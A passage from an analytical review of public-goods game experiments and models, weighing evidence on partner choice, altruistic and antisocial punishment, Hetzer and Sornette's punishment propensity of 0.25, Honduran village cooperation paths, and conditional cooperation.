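Alger and Weibull take the chance of meeting one's own type as given, whereas Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let people choose their partners. People form pairs and agree on what each will do. A set of pairs is stable if everyone wants to keep their agreement and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Wang and Wu then compare how much people with different preferences earn.

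In one example, a pair earns the most in total when one partner gets 8 and the other gets 2. Two self-regarding people can't keep to this arrangement, because the one who gets 2 could switch and get 3. They end up with 3 each. People who care only about the pair's total earnings can keep to it, and by tossing a coin for the roles they can earn 5 each on average. But they don't mind how the total is divided, so they may also accept a partner who always takes the 8.

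Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. A morally constrained selfish person insists on behaviour that maximises the pair's total earnings and, subject to that, wants as much as possible for themselves. A parochial efficient person cares only about being paired with their own kind and, when they are, about the pair's total earnings. When preferences are visible, both do at least as well as any rival preference in every game, whatever their share of the population. No fixed weight between 0 and 1 on the partner's earnings, such as the λ in the earlier models, succeeds in every game.

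In a two-person contribution game with a multiplier between 1 and 2, the pair's total is highest when both give everything, and both then earn the same. Wang and Wu's results imply that caring about the total is enough in this game if people can see each other's preferences and choose their partners. Self-regarding people do worse because they can't sustain any giving.

When preferences are hidden, only the parochial efficient type keeps its guarantee. A morally constrained person who proposes a better arrangement to someone new can't be sure who will accept, and may end up with a partner who doesn't cooperate. A parochial person gets no satisfaction from outsiders, so they lose nothing by leaving one to look for someone of their own type. As a result, people sort themselves by whatever visible signs they have of one another's preferences, and similar people come to meet even when they aren't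 related. But the argument requires parochial people to feel differently about partners whose type they can't observe.

Choosing companions could matter a great deal in groups of four. When groups form at random, parochial altruists who make up 1 per cent of the population are almost never grouped together. If four of them could form a group, they would each earn 32, while self-regarding people would earn 20. But Wang and Wu's model covers only pairs and assumes that looking for a partner costs nothing. It identifies the matches that nobody wants to leave but doesn't describe how rare cooperators would find one another.

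## What do experiments show about the two regimes?

In a laboratory, experimenters can keep the game the same and switch punishment on or off. If Hetzer and Sornette are right, contributions should fall towards zero without punishment and settle at a positive level once punishment is strong enough. In the three experiments they use, contributions collapse without punishment and persist with it, but the players don't always settle at the same level.

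### Contributions with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the running example's game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some sessions started with the punishment rounds and others ended with them. In the stranger treatment, new groups formed at random after every round. In the partner treatment, the same four people stayed together, but their contributions appeared on screen in shuffled order each round so that nobody could build a reputation. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

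| Treatment | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When Fehr and Gächter made punishment available after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round, before players had any experience of being punished or punishing others. Contributions dropped just as quickly when the experimenters removed punishment.

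Among strangers, punishment kept contributions up but didn't lead people to settle on a common amount. Their contributions in the final round ranged over the whole scale, and only 14 per cent were at the most common level, 15. Among partners, 82.5 per cent gave the full 20 in the final round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing in the final round without it.

Hetzer and Sornette infer that players were in the coordination regime because contributions stayed roughly stable and became more alike over time. In Fehr and Gächter's data, this describes the partners better than the strangers, even though the model's players are supposed to be strangers. The standard deviation of partners' contributions was 4.5 over all rounds and 2.3 in the last round, while for strangers it was 5.9 and 5.6. The model also allows any common level of contribution to last, so it doesn't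 explain why eight of the ten partner groups ended at or very near the maximum. It leaves out the fact that partners who gave more or punished a free rider could benefit in later rounds, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gaechter, 2003) removed that possibility. No two players met more than once in the six rounds with punishment, and each unit a player spent on punishing took exactly 3 units from the target. Cooperation still thrived when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gaechter attribute the punishment to anger and other negative emotions towards defectors.

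A punisher might still hope to improve how the target treats other people. To test this, Fudenberg and Pathak (2009), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, had strangers play ten rounds in which they learned how much they had been punished either after each round or only at the end of the session, when it was too late to change their behaviour. People punished and kept contributing in both conditions, and Hetzer and Sornette report no significant difference between them. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, and that fear of punishment can sustain contributions as effectively as punishment itself. This fits Hetzer and Sornette's assumption that people punish without calculating the return.

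### How good is the match with 0.25?

Hetzer and Sornette pooled the data on 440 subjects from these experiments. For each pair of players who gave different amounts, they divided what the higher contributor spent on punishing the lower one by the difference between their contributions. The median was 0.25, exactly the propensity to punish (k) that their formula predicts. They report an interval of 0.25 to 0.25 around this median.

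The interval probably has no width because people contributed and punished in whole units. Someone who spends 1 unit on a gap of 4, 2 on a gap of 8 or 5 on a gap of 20 has a k of exactly 0.25, so many observations can share that value. If 45 per cent of the values are below 0.25, 10 per cent are equal to it and 45 per cent are above, the median of a new sample will be exactly 0.25 unless the share on one side rises by 5 percentage points, which is unlikely in a sample of thousands of pairs. Hetzer and Sornette calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples from the data, so nearly every draw would give the same median. The interval shows that the median falls within a cluster of identical values, but not how precisely the experiments measured people's willingness to punish.

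The match also depends on the choice of statistic. In their 2009 article, Hetzer and Sornette averaged the values within each group from the first two experiments. The distribution of these averages peaked near 0.2, and the slope of the line relating average spending to the gap in contributions was also near 0.2. The own-payoff version of the theory, in which players maximise what they earn rather than their lead over others, predicts 0.2. Darcet and Sornette reported a striking agreement between that prediction and the 2002 experiment. A lopsided distribution can have a median of 0.25 and a peak of 0.2, but then the data don't favour either version. The peak could also result from players spending in whole units, because people often contribute multiples of 5, and spending 1 unit on a gap of 5 gives 0.2.

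Another problem with the first experiment is that Hetzer and Sornette treat its punishment efficiency (r) as 3, but Fehr and Gächter's rules didn't set a fixed value. Players bought punishment points, each removing a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and additional points became more expensive. If the target had earned 30, the efficiency was as follows.

| Points bought | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Efficiency |
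|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The predicted k is very sensitive to this number. At an efficiency of 2 it would be 0.5, twice the observed median.

The formula contains only the group size and the punishment efficiency, so even a precise match wouldn't show that people punish because they dislike disadvantageous inequity. The 2009 simulation provides better evidence for that preference, provided that its rules for learning and survival are right. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the distribution of k under disadvantageous inequity aversion from the experimental one (p about 0.2), but it clearly rejected the distributions under the other four preferences.

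### What happens when punishment becomes cheaper?

All three experiments used groups of four and an efficiency of about 3, so they test only one of the formula's predictions. A habit of spending about a quarter of any shortfall, whatever the rules, would explain the results equally well. Changing the efficiency would distinguish this habit from the formula, as these figures for groups of four show.

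| Efficiency (r) | Predicted k | Predicted damage per unit of shortfall | Damage if k is always 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

This formula and the own-payoff one both imply that each punisher does less damage when punishment becomes cheaper, but experiments suggest the opposite. In *Do Non-Strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2006) varied the price of punishment and found that people bought more of it when it was cheaper. Darcet and Sornette cite this experiment as a sign that k may stay almost constant as efficiency changes. In their own simulations, they observed a weaker response than their formula predicts.

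A constant k would undermine the formula but not the idea of two regimes. If k is always 0.25, undercutting a group of four stops paying in relative terms once the efficiency exceeds 5/3 (about 1.67). Contributions should decline below that point and can last above it. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, found this kind of pattern, in which contributions rose with the efficiency of punishment, and punishment below a certain efficiency couldn't prevent their decline. The evidence for a threshold is therefore stronger than the evidence that evolution set k at 0.25.

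Neither study varied group size. With an efficiency of 3, Hetzer and Sornette's formula predicts that k falls from 0.25 in groups of four to 0.1 in groups of ten. A good test would let people contribute and punish in much smaller units, so that 0.2 and 0.25 wouldn't be such convenient values. It would also raise the multiplier, which should lower k only in the own-payoff version.

### Two paths in Honduran villages

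Without punishment, contributions don't always collapse as quickly as they did among Fehr and Gächter's students. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Players stayed in the same anonymous group of five for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In each round they received 12 lempiras and could contribute any part of it. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so the per-head return was 0.4, as in the running example. The stakes were high because players usually earned between 98 and 290 lempiras in a session, while a typical cash income was about 50 lempiras a day.

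The average contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but individual contributions diverged, and after the third round their distribution had two peaks. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a model with two states, a low one averaging 4.09 lempiras and a high one averaging 9.05. In each round, a player had about a 1 per cent chance of leaving the low state and a 3 per cent chance of leaving the high one. A village was more likely than not to end with high contributions once about 60 per cent of its players started above 5.75 lempiras.

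This looks like the critical share of cooperators in a coordination game, but it could arise without players influencing one another. Of the 1,527 people who gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round, 69 per cent also did so in the last. Of the 1,064 who began lower, 18 per cent ended at 6 or more. If every village followed these rates, one that started with a share s of high contributors would end with a share of

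0.18 + 0.51s

This passes one half when s is about 62 per cent, which is within the study's confidence interval of 55 to 64 per cent. So if a village counts as high when most of its players are high, people's tendency to keep doing what they did at first is enough to produce the threshold.

Another of the study's results fits poorly with a tipping point. On average, players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras gave more in the next round, and those who gave more than 5.75 gave less. In a stag hunt, a population on either side of the tipping point moves away from it. We would expect movement towards the middle if contributions varied from round to round around a typical level.

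The best evidence that players influenced each other is an estimate that when the other members of a group gave 1 lempira more, a player gave about 1 lempira more in the next round. To separate influence from shared circumstances, the researchers used the others' contributions two rounds earlier to predict those of the previous round. This works only if the earlier contributions affect a player solely through the later ones, but players who remember both rounds may respond to both. In a simpler model without this correction, the others' previous contributions had almost no effect.

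If players match changes in their group's giving one for one, early differences between groups could last. But Papamichalis and colleagues' theory of the split assumes that people dislike giving the same amount as their group. That assumption produces evolutionary branching but is hard to reconcile with players following their group so closely.

A player's own first contribution was by far the strongest predictor of later ones. Men gave about 0.57 lempiras more per round than women. Each additional friend in the village was associated with 0.03 lempiras more, or 0.3 out of 12 for ten friends. People with more schooling also gave slightly more, while food insecurity, the study's measure of poverty, made no detectable difference. Papamichalis and colleagues suggest that getting well-connected people to contribute early could put a village on the high-contribution path. The experiment didn't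 test this, and the small association with friendship gives it limited support.

### Conditional cooperators and the decline in contributions

To see whether people respond to others' contributions, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. One of these answers could determine their payment, so the question wasn't hypothetical. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. In a larger experiment, reported in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010), the shares were about 55 and 23 per cent. Most of the remaining people gave more as others' contributions rose to a middling level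 and less beyond it, or followed no clear pattern.

If 23 per cent of people are free riders and groups of four form at random, about 65 per cent of groups have at least one. But Fischbacher and Gächter argue that contributions would fall even without free riders, because conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than they expect from others. Suppose preferences stay fixed, but each round people expect the previous round's average and give 90 per cent of it. An average of 10 in the first round then falls to 3.9 by the tenth. If 23 per cent give nothing and the rest still give 90 per cent of what they expect, it falls to about 0.4.

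In *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) model players who try out different contributions and tend to repeat those that would have served them well in earlier rounds. Some players care only about their own earnings, while others also value the group's average earnings (with weight β) and dislike earning less than that average (with weight γ).

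In the running example, one more unit costs the giver 0.6 and raises the average payoff by 0.15, so the giver drops 0.75 relative to the average. A player with β = 6 and γ = 1 who has given less than the average contribution is ahead, and another unit is worth −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 to them. Once they have given more than the average and fallen behind, another unit is worth 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45. The player therefore matches the average contribution. A player with the same β who didn't mind being behind would always give everything.

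The model thus produces conditional cooperation without having conditional cooperators built in as a type of person. Arifovic and Ledyard report that it reproduces five regularities from many experiments, including the restart effect, in which contributions rise again when experimenters announce a fresh start. The model succeeds with both ingredients together, so we can't infer from this how much of the behaviour would remain if all the players were self-regarding.

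### Do people care about others, or learn what pays?

Burton-Chellew and West think learning explains most of the decline in contributions. In their view, people contribute at first because the game is unfamiliar, then contribute less as they discover that giving loses them money. They tested this in *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games* (2013). Some participants didn't know they were playing with other people, and saw only a "black box" that took money and paid some back. They contributed about as much as participants who knew they were in a group. Showing people more clearly how their contributions benefited others made them give less.

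With El Mouden, they also found in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016) that people matched the contributions of computers much as they matched those of humans, although giving to a computer helps nobody. Many also believed, wrongly, that the most profitable contribution depended on what the others gave. In 2022 Burton-Chellew found that the restart effect also occurred among people who knew their companions were computers, and that it disappeared when companions couldn't see contributions. That suggests people were partly confused and partly trying to influence others for their own benefit.

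On this old disagreement, Papamichalis and colleagues cite Andreoni's 1995 estimate that about half of initial contributions are intentional kindness rather than confusion, and a 1997 study by Palfrey and Prisbrey that attributes little to altruism after accounting for errors. Hetzer and Sornette's 2009 analysis of Fehr and Gächter's data also gives some support for learning. Players who had changed their contribution and then received more from the common pot tended to change it again in the same direction. When Hetzer and Sornette added this habit to their simulation, cooperation collapsed without punishment but remained stable at a k of 0.2.

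Recent experiments haven't settled the question. *The Nature and Motivation of Human Cooperation from Variant Public Goods Games* reports that 224 students in Nanjing tried to profit from others' contributions when competing within their group, but returned cooperation when their group competed with another. Their social value orientation, a measure of how people prefer to divide money between themselves and others, explained less of this behavior than self-interest did. But this measure may miss preferences that depend on how others behave.

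The Honduran results are mixed on whether people give because they are confused. The number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224 over ten rounds, as we would expect if some were learning that giving loses money. But the number giving everything hardly changed, and people with more schooling gave slightly more. If confusion were the main reason for giving, we might expect them to give less, although people with more schooling also differ from others in many other ways.

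The computer experiments show that the share of conditional cooperators is not a reliable measure of the share of people with fairness preferences. But gradual learning from one's own earnings can't explain why Fehr and Gächter's students gave more in the very first round with punishment possible. They must have anticipated punishment, which self-regarding people can also do. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why Fudenberg and Pathak's players paid for punishment that couldn't change anyone's behaviour until the session was over.

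The motives behind punishing therefore matter more for the two regimes than the motives behind contributing. At a k of 0.25, anyone who contributes less than the rest of the group loses money, so someone who learns only from their own earnings would soon learn to match the others. Without punishment, the same person would learn to give nothing, and cooperation would last only among people who care about others.

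### When people punish those who give more

Hetzer and Sornette's model allows players to punish only those who gave less. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players also punished some group members who had given more than average, though much less severely and without a clear pattern. Darcet and Sornette's prediction for the 2002 experiment also underestimates such punishment, because it implies almost none for the highest contributors, who received some.

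This behaviour is common in other places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with students in 16 cities, with the same group size, multiplier and punishment efficiency as the running example. They called punishment antisocial if its target had given at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in cities such as Boston, Nottingham and Zurich. In others, including Athens and Muscat, people punished high contributors about as severely as they punished free riders. Average contributions with punishment available ranged from 5.7 out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more severe where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker.

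We can add this behaviour to Hetzer and Sornette's model. Suppose that players also spend a units on punishing a companion for each unit by which that companion gave more than they did. If a share q of the others give more than a particular player, giving one more unit changes that player's position relative to the average of the others by

8kq − 8a(1 − q) − 1

The first term is the gain from narrowing the gap with those who give more, and the second is the loss from widening the gap with those who give less. When k is 0.25, the best contribution falls as antisocial punishment grows.

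| Antisocial punishment (a) | Best contribution, as a percentile of the others' contributions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50th (the median) |
| 0.05 | 42nd |
| 0.1 | 36th |
| 0.25 | 25th |

To keep the best contribution at the median, k has to rise to 0.25 + a. If people punish high contributors as hard as low ones, no value of k is enough, because k and a rise together. A group where everyone gives the same amount can still hold its level, because the threshold for undercutting remains 0.125. But where contributions keep varying, they drift downwards. The model can therefore account for low contributions in a society that punishes heavily, if it includes punishment of high contributors, which Hetzer and Sornette leave out.

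The differences between the cities also make it harder to argue that k has a single evolved value. Hetzer and Sornette describe k as a norm shared within a culture and derive it from the rules of the game, but the 16 groups of students played by the same rules and punished very differently. If culture determines whom people punish and how hard, a median from a few experiments in similar societies can't represent human behaviour in general.

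### Forming a coalition first

Groups may also cooperate more if willing contributors can find one another before they decide. In *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025) study players who give everything or nothing and care about both their own earnings and those of the group's lowest earner. Players differ in the weight λ they place on their own earnings, and each player's λ is known only to that player.

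If somebody else is already giving, contributors earn the least, and another contribution helps them. Giving is then worthwhile for anyone whose λ is below the per-head return. But the first person to give becomes the lowest earner. In the running example, that person's earnings, and with them the lowest earnings in the group, fall from 20 to 8, so nobody wants to go first. Players with a λ below 0.4 therefore face a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

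Ball and colleagues let players choose whether to join a coalition before anyone contributes. Everyone then learns how many joined, and the members vote on whether to give. The majority decision binds all members, while outsiders choose for themselves. In the model, people with a low enough λ join and vote to give, and the rest stay out. In the laboratory, the coalition stage sorted players by their preferences and raised contributions. A higher per-head return also led to larger coalitions.

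The return determines how large a coalition must be to benefit its members. At a return of 0.4, two members who each give 20 get back only 16 each, while three get back 24 each. If λ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, as Ball and colleagues assume, about 18 per cent of groups of four contain at least three people with a λ below 0.4. At a return of 0.75, two members are enough, and about 95 per cent of groups contain at least two people who would join.

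The binding vote helps people coordinate and also prevents members from joining and then keeping their money. Part of the increase in contributions may come from that commitment rather than from better information about who is willing to give. The vote doesn't bind people who stay out, and they can still earn more than the members by giving nothing.
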